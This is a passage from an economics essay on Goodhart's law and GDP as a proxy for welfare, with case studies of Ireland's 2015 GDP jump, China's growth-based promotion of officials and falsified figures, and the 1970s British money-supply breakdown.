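With a correlation of 0.98, the gap accounts for 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, of the variation in GDP per head. Countries differ in income by large ratios, so we work in logarithms. Suppose one standard deviation is a factor of three for both GDP and welfare, which is about right for GDP. A country near the top of the table might have nine times the average GDP per head, which is two standard deviations above average. After shrinkage, its expected welfare is 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 standard deviations above average, or 8.6 times the average. GDP overstates the country's welfare by only about 4%.

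This is hard to reconcile with a typical difference of 35%. Under the same assumptions, the scatter around the line relating welfare to GDP would produce a median difference of only about 15%. Much of the rest probably comes from differences that don't affect the correlation. Welfare is more unequal between countries than income is, so the line is steeper than one-to-one, and a country can be exactly on it while its welfare is far below its relative income. The comparison also uses the United States as its base, so anything unusual about American life shifts every other country's figure by the same factor. Neither effect changes the order of the other countries, so the 4% is more relevant for ranking them.

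This estimate could be wrong in either direction, because Jones and Klenow's measure also has errors. They apply one set of preferences to everybody, use life expectancy as a stand-in for health, and leave out the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. Random errors in their data would lower the correlation and make GDP look slightly worse than it is. Leaving out things that GDP also leaves out makes GDP look better than it is, and this effect may be larger. If their measure had a correlation of 0.9 with true welfare, and the part it missed were unrelated to income, GDP's correlation with true welfare would be about 0.88, and the gap's share of the variation would be 22%.

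### The case for GDP

Evidence that doesn't depend on Jones and Klenow's choices also favours GDP. MoneyWeek's *In defence of GDP, the much-maligned measure of growth* collects much of it. In countries with higher GDP per head, people live longer and get more education, fewer infants die, and fewer people are extremely poor. The economist Justin Wolfers calculated a correlation of more than 0.8 between GDP and how people rate their own lives. Replacing GDP with surveys of happiness, as some critics propose, would therefore leave most countries in a similar order.

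A correlation of 0.8 implies that the gap accounts for 36% of the variation, far more than 4%. Some of that must be noise in the surveys, because people in different countries may use the same scale differently, so GDP's own share is probably below 36%.

Another economist, Brian Albrecht, explains the pattern by arguing that hospitals, schools and clean technology all cost money, and that GDP measures how much a country can currently produce to pay for them. He considers pollution the nearest thing to an exception, since it tends to rise early in a country's growth, but says it falls again once the country can afford to prevent it. Changes over time also support the defenders, because GDP understated the improvement in welfare. Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, welfare by Jones and Klenow's measure grew by an average of 3.1% a year and income by 2.1%. The difference was mostly due to people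 living longer.

Albrecht's main example compares South Korea and Bhutan. General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961 and made economic growth the aim. Since then GDP has grown enormously, life expectancy has risen and far fewer children die. The king of Bhutan announced in 1972 that gross national happiness would replace GDP. Bhutan is still much poorer than South Korea, its people report being less happy than South Koreans, and international surveys show that Bhutanese happiness has fallen.

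South Korea's record is good evidence that a government can pursue growth for decades and have welfare rise along with GDP. The comparison with Bhutan is weaker evidence, because the countries differ in far more than their official goals and someone looking for a contrast can choose the pair that shows it best. It still illustrates the general pattern that when one country produces many times as much per person as another, its people are nearly always better off.

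### Why the correlation doesn't settle the order of the top few

People often use a GDP ranking to compare countries that are close together, for example to see whether the country in third place is really doing better than the one in sixth. The high correlation between GDP and welfare is little help here because it comes mostly from the enormous differences between rich and poor countries. Among countries with similar incomes, GDP varies too little to explain much of the difference in welfare, while the gap between GDP and welfare varies as much as it does across all countries.

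The model puts numbers on this. With a correlation of 0.98 and a standard deviation of a factor of three, a country's welfare commonly differs by about a quarter from what its GDP would lead one to expect. That hardly matters in a comparison between countries whose incomes differ tenfold. It matters a great deal when the incomes differ by a tenth:

| How much higher one country's GDP per head is | Chance that its welfare is also higher |
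| --- | --- |
| 10% | 62% |
| 25% | 76% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 100% | 99% |

As a pair, South Korea and Bhutan belong at the bottom of this table, while neighbours in a ranking of rich countries usually belong near the top. American GDP per head was about 49% higher than French, so the model gives the United States a 90% chance of being ahead in welfare. By Jones and Klenow's measure, it was ahead by only 9%. A surprise at least that large, in either direction, should occur in about a third of all pairs.

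The same effect appears in correlations within groups of countries. Among countries whose incomes vary a fifth as much as the world's, the correlation between GDP and welfare would be about 0.70. If their incomes varied a tenth as much, it would be 0.44. GDP is as accurate in these groups as it is worldwide, but telling such similar countries apart requires a more precise measure.

All these figures are based on the assumption that the gap varies equally in every country. If it varies more in some countries, they will be overrepresented at the top, and GDP will be a worse guide there.

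### Ireland in 2015

In March 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) estimated that the country's GDP had grown by 7.8% in 2015, already the best figure in Europe according to Fox News (2016). In July it revised this to 26.3%. According to the CSO's *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016), a press statement issued the next day, consumer spending grew by 4.5% in 2015, employment by 2.6% and the volume of retail sales by 8.2%. If consumer spending is a rough guide to how much better off people were, more than four fifths of the GDP growth did not reflect an improvement in their living standards.

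This happened because a few multinationals that already had subsidiaries in Ireland transferred entire balance sheets there, according to the Economic Statistics Review Group (2016), a panel the CSO set up in response. The transfers added €300 billion to Ireland's stock of capital, most of it intellectual property such as patents and software. *Irish GDP Growth in 2015* (Khder, Montornès and Ragache, 2020) describes how this reached GDP. An Irish subsidiary that owns the design of a smartphone can hire a factory in a second country to make the phones and then sell them in a third. The phones never enter Ireland, but the subsidiary owns them throughout, so the accounts record the sale as an Irish export. Exports of this kind rose by €60 billion in one year, in an economy whose GDP had been €195 billion.

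Tax was part of the attraction. Ireland taxed company profits at 12.5%, and companies could deduct the cost of intellectual property even when they had bought it from another part of the same group. This deduction could eliminate the tax on income from that property.

Suppose the subsidiary sells phones for €100 million. It pays the foreign factory €40 million and its Irish staff €2 million, and writes off €30 million as depreciation on its patents, which leaves €28 million in profit. The Irish government takes 12.5% of the profit in tax, or €3.5 million, and the other €24.5 million belongs to the parent company abroad.

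| Measure | Calculation | Addition (€ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDP | 100 − 40 | 60 |
| Gross national income | GDP minus profit belonging to foreign owners | 35.5 |
| Modified gross national income | Also minus depreciation on the patents | 5.5 |

Irish residents receive €5.5 million in wages and tax. Gross national income used to be the usual remedy for Ireland's GDP, because it counts what residents earn instead of what the country produces and so removes the profits of foreign owners. But it is still a gross measure, so it includes the €30 million of depreciation, which will never reach anyone in Ireland. Honohan (2021), in *Is Ireland really the most prosperous country in Europe?*, attributes the 26% growth to the jump in depreciation, while Khder and colleagues emphasise exports. The two explanations are compatible, since the export revenue covers the depreciation.

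The 26 per cent figure was correct as a measure of production under the agreed rules, but useless as a measure of how much better off Irish people had become. The OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) defends it because control of the assets seemed to have moved to Ireland along with the legal title, and the international rules assign production to whoever bears the risks and takes the rewards. An independent Irish company that bought the same patents would have raised GDP by as much. The OECD nevertheless thought the case called for care in using GDP to judge material well-being. The Irish government, in an answer recorded by the Oireachtas (2016), the country's parliament, said the changes had no direct bearing on jobs or wealth creation for Irish citizens.

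### Ireland's modified measure

The review group recommended the modified measure in the last row of the table, and the CSO now publishes it every year. It is gross national income minus three items. The CSO's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results* gives the amounts for 2025: €69 billion of depreciation on intellectual property, €10 billion of depreciation on leasing companies' aircraft, and €16 billion of income belonging to companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland but have mostly foreign shareholders. Ireland's GDP that year was €602 billion and its modified national income was €334 billion, or 55% of GDP.

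If the difference were a constant proportion, Irish GDP would still show which years were good. It isn't constant. These are the growth rates after inflation, calculated from the CSO's series:

| Year | GDP | Modified national income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 8.2% | 4.6% |
| 2023 | −3.3% | 6.1% |
| 2024 | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| 2025 | 8.0% | 4.7% |

Of these four years, Ireland's two best by GDP were its two worst by modified national income, and choosing the best year by GDP would have meant choosing the worst by the other measure. Four years are too few to establish a pattern, and in 2021 both measures grew very fast. In 2025, the latest full year, sectors dominated by multinationals grew by 14.5% and produced half of all value added, while the domestic sectors grew by 2.2%, according to the CSO's *GDP grew by 8.0% in 2025 driven by multinational-dominated sectors* (2026).

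Ireland's GDP has continued to swing. It fell by 7.9% in the first quarter of 2026 from the quarter before, according to AJ Bell's *Irish first-quarter economic slide less harsh than estimated* (2026), and the statistics office had first estimated the fall at 13%. Over the same three months, domestic demand, adjusted to exclude trade in intellectual property and leased aircraft, rose by 0.3%. The Irish Times' *Ireland’s economic leprechaun is running amok in Europe* (2026) complains that Irish figures now determine whether Europe as a whole appears to be growing.

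Honohan, a former governor of Ireland's central bank, calculated how the adjustment changes the country's rank. In 2019, Ireland ranked second in the European Union by GDP per head, but eighth when he replaced Irish GDP with modified national income and left the other countries' figures unchanged. It ranked twelfth by actual individual consumption, which counts what households buy and what the government provides to individuals, such as health care and schooling. Ireland ranks lower on that measure partly because its prices are high. The Irish Times (2025) repeated the first calculation with newer data and found that Ireland fell from second place to fourth, and from 211% of the EU average to about 124%. Ireland is prosperous by any of these measures, but the alternatives to GDP remove most of its lead over the rest of Europe.

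### Who else is at the top

Luxembourg, the only EU country ahead of Ireland, has a different problem. Many people who work there live across the border. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, explains that these workers contribute to Luxembourg's GDP but don't count as part of its population (quoted in Courthouse News, 2025). GDP per head therefore divides the output of residents and commuters by the number of residents alone, which inflates the figure. The National Statistical Institute's *Actual individual consumption per capita in the EU*, a Bulgarian release of Eurostat data, puts Luxembourg's GDP per head 139% above the EU average and Ireland's 138% above. By consumption per head in 2025, Luxembourg was still first, but only 45% above the average, followed by Germany at 20% and the Netherlands at 19%.

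Oil can have a similar effect, because GDP doesn't subtract the oil used up, just as it doesn't subtract felled forests. In the World Bank's figures for 2017, only Qatar and Singapore had a higher GDP per head than Ireland among countries with more than half a million people. In Honohan's comparison of consumption for the same year, Singapore came 12th, Ireland 21st and Qatar lower still.

Consumption isn't welfare either. It leaves out leisure and length of life, and it gives no weight to savings, which may be unfair to countries that save heavily, such as Qatar and Singapore. But a fall from the top three to twelfth or below is too large to ignore, and the countries it affects are all small enough for a few companies, a gas field or a stream of commuters to change the national average. Khder and colleagues point out that the transfers of 2015 were so visible partly because Ireland accounts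 for only about 2% of the euro area's GDP. The same €300 billion would have made much less difference to Germany.

So the gap does vary more in some countries than in others. Relative to the EU average, Ireland's GDP per head is about 1.7 times its modified national income per head, and Luxembourg's is about 1.65 times its consumption per head. Given Jones and Klenow's correlation of 0.98, we would expect an overstatement that large in only about one country in a hundred, though the comparison is rough because they used different measures. Of the EU's 27 members, the two with such overstatements rank first and second in GDP per head.

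A 4% discount on every country would be much too small for these two and unnecessary for many others. Discounting all small, rich economies would also be a mistake, since Norway, a small country with plenty of oil, came third in the world by consumption. Someone choosing a country to learn from would do better to shortlist countries by GDP and then check each one's household consumption.

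## Chinese officials promoted for economic growth

Ireland's strange GDP figures mostly affected what people believed about Ireland, but in China a misleading figure might have put the wrong person in charge of a province. Many economists think that for several decades the Communist Party promoted the local leaders whose regions had the fastest GDP growth. Growth would then have been a proxy for a leader's ability, though it also depended on luck and local circumstances. This claim about promotions is disputed, and the evidence for it is weakest for the most senior local leaders.

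### The promotion tournament

A party secretary and a lower-ranking governor lead each province. Cities and counties have similar pairs. The party authorities one level up appoint all these leaders, so an ambitious mayor has to impress the provincial leadership more than the city's residents.

Xu (2011), in *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development*, explains why growth might be a reasonable way to judge provincial leaders. A province's growth depends partly on how hard its leaders work, which Beijing can't observe, and partly on luck. A governor whose province does badly can blame luck, but the excuse is unconvincing if similar provinces are prospering. Chinese provinces have broadly similar economies, so the same booms and slumps reach most of them. In the Soviet Union each ministry ran a single industry, so a minister could more plausibly blame a bad year in that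 industry.

In the model that Xu uses, a comparison between two regions is informative if knowing one region's luck leaves little uncertainty about the other's. If luck is normally distributed with variance σ² in both regions, and its correlation between them is r, the variance that remains is

Var(A | B) = σ²(1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.9, 19% of the original variance remains, compared with 75% at a correlation of 0.5. Comparing provinces removes the luck they share, but not the effects of a flood or a new oil field in just one of them.

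In *晋升锦标赛* ("Promotion Tournament"), Zhou Li-An, a Peking University economist who helped develop the tournament theory, collects signs that officials took growth seriously. He points out that China is the only country to publish GDP for the nation, its provinces, its cities and its counties, and that local leaders like to quote their region's rank. From the five-year plan that began in 1986 until 2015, provinces on average set higher growth targets than the central government, cities higher than provinces, and counties higher still. In a 1998 survey of 121 fairly senior local officials at the Central Party School, 52% named achievements as the main factor in promotion, 22% named opportunity and 18% connections. But people at a party school had some reason to give the flattering answer, and "achievements" can mean more than growth.

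The written rules give growth a much smaller role. According to Su and Tao, in *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (2024), work achievements are one of five criteria for assessing an official, and growth is only part of that criterion. The final rating depends on the votes of colleagues and subordinates and the judgement of superiors. The Party also treats assessment and promotion as separate procedures. It first tried out formal assessments on county leaders in 1988 and extended them to other levels only a decade later, so they can't explain the rapid growth of the early 1980s. Zhou replies that practice can differ from the documents. Pupils will compete to be named model students even if the school has no scoring formula, as long as they know what the teachers care about.

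### Did growth win promotions?

The best-known evidence for the tournament comes from *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), which compares the promotions and dismissals of top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 with growth in their provinces. The study allows for lasting differences between provinces and for changes that affected the whole country in a given year. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's time in office mattered more than growth in any one year.

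Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, reached the opposite conclusion about the Party's elite. They built a database of members of the Central Committee, the body of a few hundred people from which the top leaders come, and estimated each member's rank. They found no evidence that growth had helped members rank higher at any party congress since the economic reforms began. Ties to top leaders' factions, education and the amount of revenue a member's province collected did help. Rank within the Central Committee isn't the same as promotion out of a province, so both studies could be right. But if Party leaders had valued growth as highly as the tournament theory implies, it should have helped members rank higher.

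Li and Zhou's result has also been challenged by Tao Ran and colleagues, who reported in 2010 that it disappeared once they had corrected errors in the data. Zhou replies that they used different sources and defined promotion differently, for instance treating a governor's move to deputy minister as a sideways step. Tao's team did reproduce a related result, that leaders were more likely to be promoted if growth was faster than under their predecessors, but it vanished when they also adjusted the predecessors' growth for national conditions. Zhou sees no reason to prefer the second version, which is fair, but a finding that depends on this choice is not robust.

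Su and Tao have since tested the theory on all provincial party secretaries and governors from 1978 to 2020. About one in ten won promotion in a typical year. They measured each province's growth relative to the rest of the country, averaged over the leader's time in office. They estimated that a leader whose average was one standard deviation higher was 0.2 percentage points less likely to be promoted, with a 95% confidence interval for the change from about −1.2 to +0.9 points. Having worked with the top leader at the time raised the chance by 7.5 points. Growth had no clear effect under any of the four main leaders from Deng Xiaoping to Xi Jinping, so the choice of years probably doesn't explain why these results conflict with Li and Zhou's.

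The evidence for cities is mixed. Wiebe, in *Essays in Chinese political economy*, found no link between growth and promotion among city leaders, then reanalysed the main papers that had reported one. He concludes in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021) that their results came from data errors or didn't survive reasonable changes to the analysis. Luo and Qin, whom Zhou cites, did find a link in data from 2000 to 2018. The evidence looks stronger for counties. Landry, Lü and Duan found that growth mattered more at lower ranks, and particularly helped county leaders.

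Neither main account of this dispute is neutral, because Zhou co-wrote the original study and Su and Tao both took part in the failed replication of 2010. But Su and Tao's data cover far more years, and the interval around their estimate makes a large effect unlikely. Growth probably did little for provincial leaders' careers but helped county leaders' careers somewhat.

### Thirty-one provinces and no cheating

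If the Party had promoted purely by growth, it would have had the basketball coach's problem even if officials had reported growth honestly. China has 31 provinces, counting the large cities and autonomous regions of the same rank. Suppose a leader's ability explains a quarter of the variance in growth between them, and ability and growth are both normally distributed. The correlation between ability and growth is then √0.25, or 0.5.

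The largest of 31 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. The leader of the fastest-growing province is therefore expected to be 0.5 × 2.06 = 1.03 standard deviations above average in ability. That level of ability is higher than about 85% of leaders have, so growth does help identify able leaders, but it is only half as far above average as the province's growth.

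Suppose provinces grow by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The fastest-growing province then grows by about 14.1%, which is 4.1 points above average. Its leader contributed about 1 of those points, and luck and circumstance contributed the other 3.1. If the same leader took over an average province with average luck, we should expect it to grow by 11%. The chance that this leader is also the ablest of the 31 is a little under one in five.

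Judging leaders on several years of growth helps, which makes Li and Zhou's finding about averages a point in the system's favour. How much it helps depends on what the other three quarters of the variance consist of. A good harvest may not be repeated next year, but a port on the coast is there every year. The table gives the expected ability of the winner, in standard deviations above average:

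| Years of growth averaged | If all the luck is new each year | If half of it is permanent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.63 | 1.23 |
| No limit | 2.06 | 1.30 |

When some cities have permanent advantages, watching a leader for longer soon stops helping. A better method is to follow leaders who move between cities. If growth picks up wherever a particular mayor goes, the mayor probably deserves some of the credit. Yao and Zhang used such moves to separate the effects of leaders from those of their cities, and found that a leader's own contribution predicted promotion only among older leaders. Wiebe reanalysed this study too. Commenting on a summary of his work, a reader raised regression to the mean, since a "capable leader" may only have had a lucky run. Wiebe took the reader to be suggesting that leaders' effects are too small to detect, and wished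 that Yao and Zhang had calculated how large an effect must be for their data to reveal it.

Su and Tao found no effect of growth on promotion, but ability could still have a small effect. If Beijing recognises ability directly and rewards it, growth would predict promotion only weakly, because it is a noisy measure of ability. With a correlation of 0.5 between growth and ability, the effect of growth should be half the effect of ability. The top of Su and Tao's interval for growth is 0.9 points, so one standard deviation of ability would add at most about 1.8 points to the chance of promotion, compared with 7.5 points for having worked with the right person.

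### Falsified figures

The discussion so far has treated growth as outside officials' control, but an official who thinks that growth brings promotion will also try to raise it. Some of these efforts are what the Party would want, such as helping local firms find customers and loans, but others are not.

Falsifying the figures raises the proxy without raising production. This is gaming, or the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. It is also easy. Su and Tao report that many of the statistics used to assess an official come from departments that official controls, and that nobody checks them independently.

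The economists Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song estimated in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019) that official figures overstated national growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year between 2008 and 2016. China's statistics bureau already marks down the figures it gets from local governments before it publishes national GDP. To test whether the bureau marks them down enough, the economists re-estimated output from value-added tax receipts, which are harder to fake. The bureau's corrections seemed about right until 2008 and too small afterwards.

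An overstatement of this size matters a great deal for measuring China's growth, but its effect on promotions depends on how much it varies between provinces. Zhou notes that equal exaggeration everywhere would not change a contest based on relative growth. In the 31-province example, if ability contributes 1 unit of variance and luck 3, the winner's expected ability is 1.03. If falsification adds another 4 units, unrelated to ability, then ability explains only an eighth of the variance in reported growth, and the winner's expected ability falls to 0.73.

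A study of another target suggests that the damage can be worse. *The Limits of Meritocracy* examined how well mayors enforced the one-child policy. The mayors' own reported results predicted who was promoted, but a measure they hadn't manipulated did not. According to the study, the government wanted to promote on merit but underestimated how unreliable the reports were.

Zhou argues that falsification is evidence for the tournament, since nobody would risk faking GDP if it didn't matter. Falsification does show that officials thought the figures mattered, but they may only have wanted to avoid a bad rating. Su and Tao think the assessments exist mainly to punish poor performers, and an official who fears punishment also has a reason to cheat, just as one who hopes for promotion does.

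### Roads, debt and dirty air

Debt-financed building is an intervention. Unlike a false report, a new road actually raises GDP, even if nobody needs it. Borrowing lets a leader bring that growth into the current term and leave the repayments to a successor. If residents wanted the road, their welfare rises too, so the distortion is in what officials choose to build and when.

Several studies in Zhou's review find patterns of this kind:

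- Liu Shulin and colleagues found that when a local government raised its growth target by one percentage point, investment rose by 0.44 points.
- Ji Zhihong and colleagues found that lending by city banks, which local leaders can influence, peaked when the city's leader was about 54. Chances of promotion fall sharply after that age.
- Wu Min and Zhou found that spending on roads, parks and greenery rose until a leader's third year in office and then fell. Spending on drains, which few people see, followed no such pattern.
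- Wang Feng and colleagues examined joint projects with private investors between 2014 and 2016. City party secretaries who had been in office for three years or more did more of the deals that were nominally equity but really debt. Most of the increase was in central and western China, in places that were losing population, and in cities with leaders under 55.

The evidence on drains is the most persuasive of these. A mayor who was learning the job, or waiting for money to arrive, should have spent more on both roads and drains. The pattern makes more sense if the mayor was building to impress superiors. It doesn't show that those superiors judged mayors by GDP, because a superior who visits the city will also notice the parks.

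Pollution comes from intervention too, and GDP leaves out the harm it does. A mayor who tolerates dirty air can keep factories running that would otherwise have to close or pay for filters. Liang Pinghan and Gao Nan found that pollution was worse where local leaders had been in office longer, which they attribute to collusion with polluting firms. Guo Feng and Shi Qingling tested this idea with daily air-quality data. After a city changed its party secretary, sulphur dioxide, which comes largely from industry, fell markedly, while pollutants that depend less on such collusion hardly changed. If the weather or a weak economy had caused the improvement, the other pollutants should have fallen as well. These studies show that local leaders affect pollution, but the leaders might be protecting polluters for money rather than for growth.

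A contest based on rank also rewards officials for holding their rivals back. Fang and colleagues found that the leaders facing the stiffest competition for promotion bought less from firms in rival cities. Zhou and Tao Jing found that counties on the border between two provinces were more likely to be poor than other counties, especially where the two provinces were similarly developed. Officials competing for rank have less reason to build a road across such a border, because it would also help their rivals.

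### The instruction of December 2013

According to Zhou, the Party's personnel department told local authorities in December 2013 that GDP and its growth rate could not be the only main measure of an official's achievements. The order banned rankings of regions by GDP and told party committees not to grade the leaders below them simply by their place in such rankings. Zhou takes the order as evidence that judging officials this way had been common, since there would otherwise have been little reason to forbid it.

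Some behaviour did change. Li and colleagues found that after 2013 local governments became less inclined to set higher growth targets than the level of government above them. Yao Yang and colleagues studied city party secretaries aged 55 to 58, who have little time left to win promotion. Before 2012, their cities' economies rose and fell with the secretaries' terms in office, but this pattern became much weaker afterwards. Luo and Qin found that the link between growth and promotion in cities also changed markedly after the 2012 party congress.

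The timing fits the instruction only loosely, since two of these breaks come a year earlier, at the congress. Xi Jinping took over the Party at that congress and began a large campaign against corruption, and China's growth was slowing anyway. Falsification also doesn't seem to have stopped at once, since Chen and colleagues estimated that the overstatement continued until 2016.

Zhou expects that if air quality or public services replace GDP as the measure that counts, officials will compete just as hard over them and respond to each new measure as they did to growth. When higher authorities made environmental failures a bar to promotion, pollution control changed considerably, but officials still had growth targets to meet, and the two goals continued to conflict.

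## Whether GDP's failure as a welfare measure is noise, bias or gaming

Growth in a Chinese province could come from a good harvest, a road that nobody needed or invented figures. Only the harvest fits regressional Goodhart, and the usual remedy for it, discounting the top score, does little about the other two. Complaints about GDP as a measure of welfare mix the same kinds of failure. Three questions help to separate them:

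- Does the gap between GDP and welfare differ between the options under comparison?
- Is the gap unrelated to welfare?
- Is someone choosing among outcomes that already exist, or acting to change the number?

The regressional model applies only if the gap between GDP and welfare varies between options and is unrelated to welfare, and if people choose among the options without changing their GDP. The last condition comes from Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which notes that the causal form doesn't arise when people select cases that already have a high proxy value instead of raising the value themselves.

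| Case | Does the gap differ? | Is it unrelated to welfare? | Choosing or acting? | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaid care, if every country omits the same share | No | Yes | Choosing | Bias that changes no ranking |
| A spill clean-up | Very slightly | Nearly | Choosing | Regressional, but tiny |
| Prisons built to raise GDP | Yes | No | Acting | Causal |
| A ranking of countries | Yes | Partly | Choosing | Mostly regressional |
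| Falsified provincial growth | Yes | Doubtful | Officials act, then Beijing chooses | Adversarial |

Counting unpaid work in the home would have made British GDP 63% higher in 2016, according to an official estimate cited in *GDP has lost its usefulness as a measure of real growth*, by David Goodhart and Charles Goodhart, the economist behind Goodhart's law. Suppose two countries have GDPs of 100 and 90, and both figures leave out unpaid work worth 63% of GDP. Including it gives 163 and 147, so the order stays the same. If the second country's unpaid work is instead worth 90% of its GDP, its total is 171 and it moves ahead.

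Whether an omission from GDP is misleading depends on the comparison. The Goodharts point out that the share of British women in full-time paid work rose from about 25% in the late 1950s to over 70% by the late 1990s. GDP counted the added paid work but had never counted the work that women previously did at home, so comparing Britain over those decades by GDP overstates the improvement. The same omission may hardly affect a comparison with France today.

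The oil spill did open a gap between GDP and welfare, but it was far too small to matter in a ranking. Even if the whole $6 billion clean-up had counted as final spending, it would have been only about 0.04% of American GDP.

Prisons are different if a government builds them to raise GDP. Richer countries are nearly always better off because their output includes hospitals, schools and many other things that people want to buy. A government that builds a prison nobody needs raises GDP without providing any of these. Discounting the increase by a few per cent wouldn't correct for this, because the correlation between GDP and welfare across countries doesn't show how building unneeded prisons affects welfare.

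Choosing and acting can be hard to tell apart. A finance ministry might rank twenty proposals, all drawn up for other reasons, by their forecast effect on GDP. That is selection, but the ministry needs to know how closely GDP and welfare are correlated among proposals, and the 0.98 correlation is among countries. Once departments start designing proposals to score well, the ministry also has an adversarial problem.

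Weak local leaders have the most reason to exaggerate their growth figures, so Beijing can't correct for the exaggeration as it would for random noise, by giving reported growth less weight. All leaders can also exaggerate more once they know Beijing is discounting their figures.

### What Goodhart wrote about in 1975

Goodhart's law began in monetary policy. In 1970, Goodhart and Andrew Crockett, both at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people and firms in Britain would hold at given levels of income, prices and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and a stable relationship would let the Bank control the money supply through interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for ending its direct limits on bank lending, which it did in 1971. Goodhart recalls in a memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), that the equation broke down within a couple of years.

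In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, another Bank economist, Hacche, measured how badly such equations had failed. Hacche fitted them to data from 1963 to 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. For M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, the forecasts were too low in nine quarters. In eight of those, the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen by chance only about once in twenty quarters. The forecasts for M1, a narrower measure, missed by that much only twice.

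Under the new rules, the banks had begun competing for large deposits by offering much better interest rates, which attracted money into M3. Some borrowers may even have profited by borrowing money and depositing it again, which raised M3 without anybody spending more. When Hacche added the interest rate on the new deposits to the equation, the growth of M3 became easier to explain. The problem had been partly foreseen. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) describes three internal papers from 1969, one of them Goodhart's own, which argued that the Bank should keep some power to limit how hard banks bid for deposits.

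Other countries had similar trouble, and the measure of money that a central bank chose to rely on usually failed worst. In a footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia, Goodhart turned this into a joking law that a statistical pattern tends to collapse when someone relies on it for control.

Regression to the mean could explain some of this. Goodhart's encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) says that each country tended to choose the measure whose relationship with incomes had seemed most stable so far. The measure that looks most stable is probably less stable than it looks. But the regressional model would still expect it to be more stable than the others, and the chosen measures tended to become the least stable, so using them for control must have caused some of the instability.

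Gaming explains the British case poorly, although Garrabrant considers it the main mechanism behind the original law. The banks were competing for customers, not trying to meet or game a target. They could hardly have aimed at one, because the Bank and the Treasury didn't publish the money supply objectives they followed from 1971, according to *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73*. The new policy changed the relationship as a side effect, so the causal form of the law fits best.

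### Does the regressional form belong under Goodhart's law?

A critic argues in the forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* that the regressional form doesn't deserve the name Goodhart's law. If seven-footers are on average better basketball players than shorter people, height is as good a guide after the coach starts using it as it was before. On this view, the regressional form amounts only to the fact that people who can't measure something perfectly won't choose perfectly, which everyone already knew. The critic would rather reserve the name for failures beyond those that an imperfect correlation already implies.

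The critic is right about the history. Manheim and Garrabrant admit in a footnote that their categories don't match what Goodhart and others originally discussed. Goodhart's recent work concerns manipulation rather than random noise. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models an algorithm that learns from clean data and then makes predictions about people who manipulate their data at some cost to themselves.

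The mathematics mostly supports the critic too. In the additive model, the expected goal value at each score is the same whether or not anyone selects by score. The correlation between proxy and goal falls among the top scorers, but only because their scores differ less. The critic mentions this fall and reasonably sets it aside.

Still, the regressional form and Goodhart's original problem both arise only when the measure is a proxy for something else. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, gives the example of a thermostat, which uses temperature as both its measure and its target without trouble, because temperature is what people want to control. The number of smallpox infections works as a target for the same reason.

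So it is reasonable to study the two together, but calling both Goodhart's law can lead to bad decisions. Someone who hears that GDP is subject to Goodhart's law may conclude that it no longer contains useful information. If regressional error is the only problem, it still makes sense to choose by GDP, while expecting the winner's welfare to be lower than its GDP suggests.

### Is GDP too hard to game?

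An older forum post, *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, illustrates the law with Soviet factories that made tiny, useless nails when their target was the number of nails, and a few giant ones when it was the total weight. The post also mentions an article on "GDP fetishism". One reader objected that GDP, unlike a count of nails, is very hard to game. The reader added that more precise measures of welfare follow GDP so closely that switching to them would change almost no policy. The reader compared this to a dermatologist, who doesn't need to identify every skin infection exactly if there are only a few treatments.

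GDP is probably hard to fake where an independent office compiles it from many sources. It is much easier to fake where officials control the figures their careers depend on, as in China's provinces. But the objection that GDP is hard to fake applies only to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Regressional error occurs even when nobody cheats, so a proxy that was impossible to game would be the clearest example of it.

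The claim about policy is more serious. The correlation of 0.98 comes from comparing countries, so it supports this claim less than it seems to, because a government choosing a policy needs to know what the policy will do. Childcare is a case where the remedy depends on why GDP fails to measure welfare. According to Goodhart and Goodhart, both main British parties were committed to spending over £4 billion more on formal childcare, for an estimated 60,000 or so extra full-time jobs, or roughly £67,000 per job. When a parent takes a job and pays someone to look after the children, two more jobs count towards GDP. The Goodharts would let families use the subsidy to care for children at home, which would lower GDP but, they think, make many families happier.

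They may be wrong about that. Some parents want to work, and time away from a career can reduce their earnings for years. But the choice between the two policies depends largely on the value of care at home, which GDP leaves out.

### Errors in the harmless direction

All of this assumes that a proxy's errors make the chosen option worse than it looks. *The reverse Goodhart problem* questions the assumption. Take any goal V that falls short when people push the proxy U very high, and define another goal:

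V′ = 2U − V

If the proxy U is 110 and the goal V is 100, then V′ is 120. V′ exceeds the proxy by as much as V falls short of it, and in ordinary circumstances, where V is close to U, all three are about equal. By definition, pursuing a proxy achieves no more of the goal than pursuing the goal itself, but it doesn't follow that the goal eventually falls, so anyone who expects it to fall needs a reason.

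The post's more natural example uses the welfare of the worst-off person as the proxy and average welfare as the goal. If the worst-off person's welfare rises without limit, the average must rise too. A commenter doubts that the average would rise throughout, since giving absolute priority to the worst-off could leave everyone else much worse off.

Another commenter applies the argument to GDP. If V is human flourishing, V′ is "twice GDP minus human flourishing", which nobody wants. V′ is guaranteed to follow GDP because its definition includes GDP, while human flourishing has no such guarantee. GDP and flourishing go together in the countries we can observe, but a government that pursued GDP at any cost would soon move outside the range of conditions found in those countries, and there would be little reason to expect the correlation to continue.

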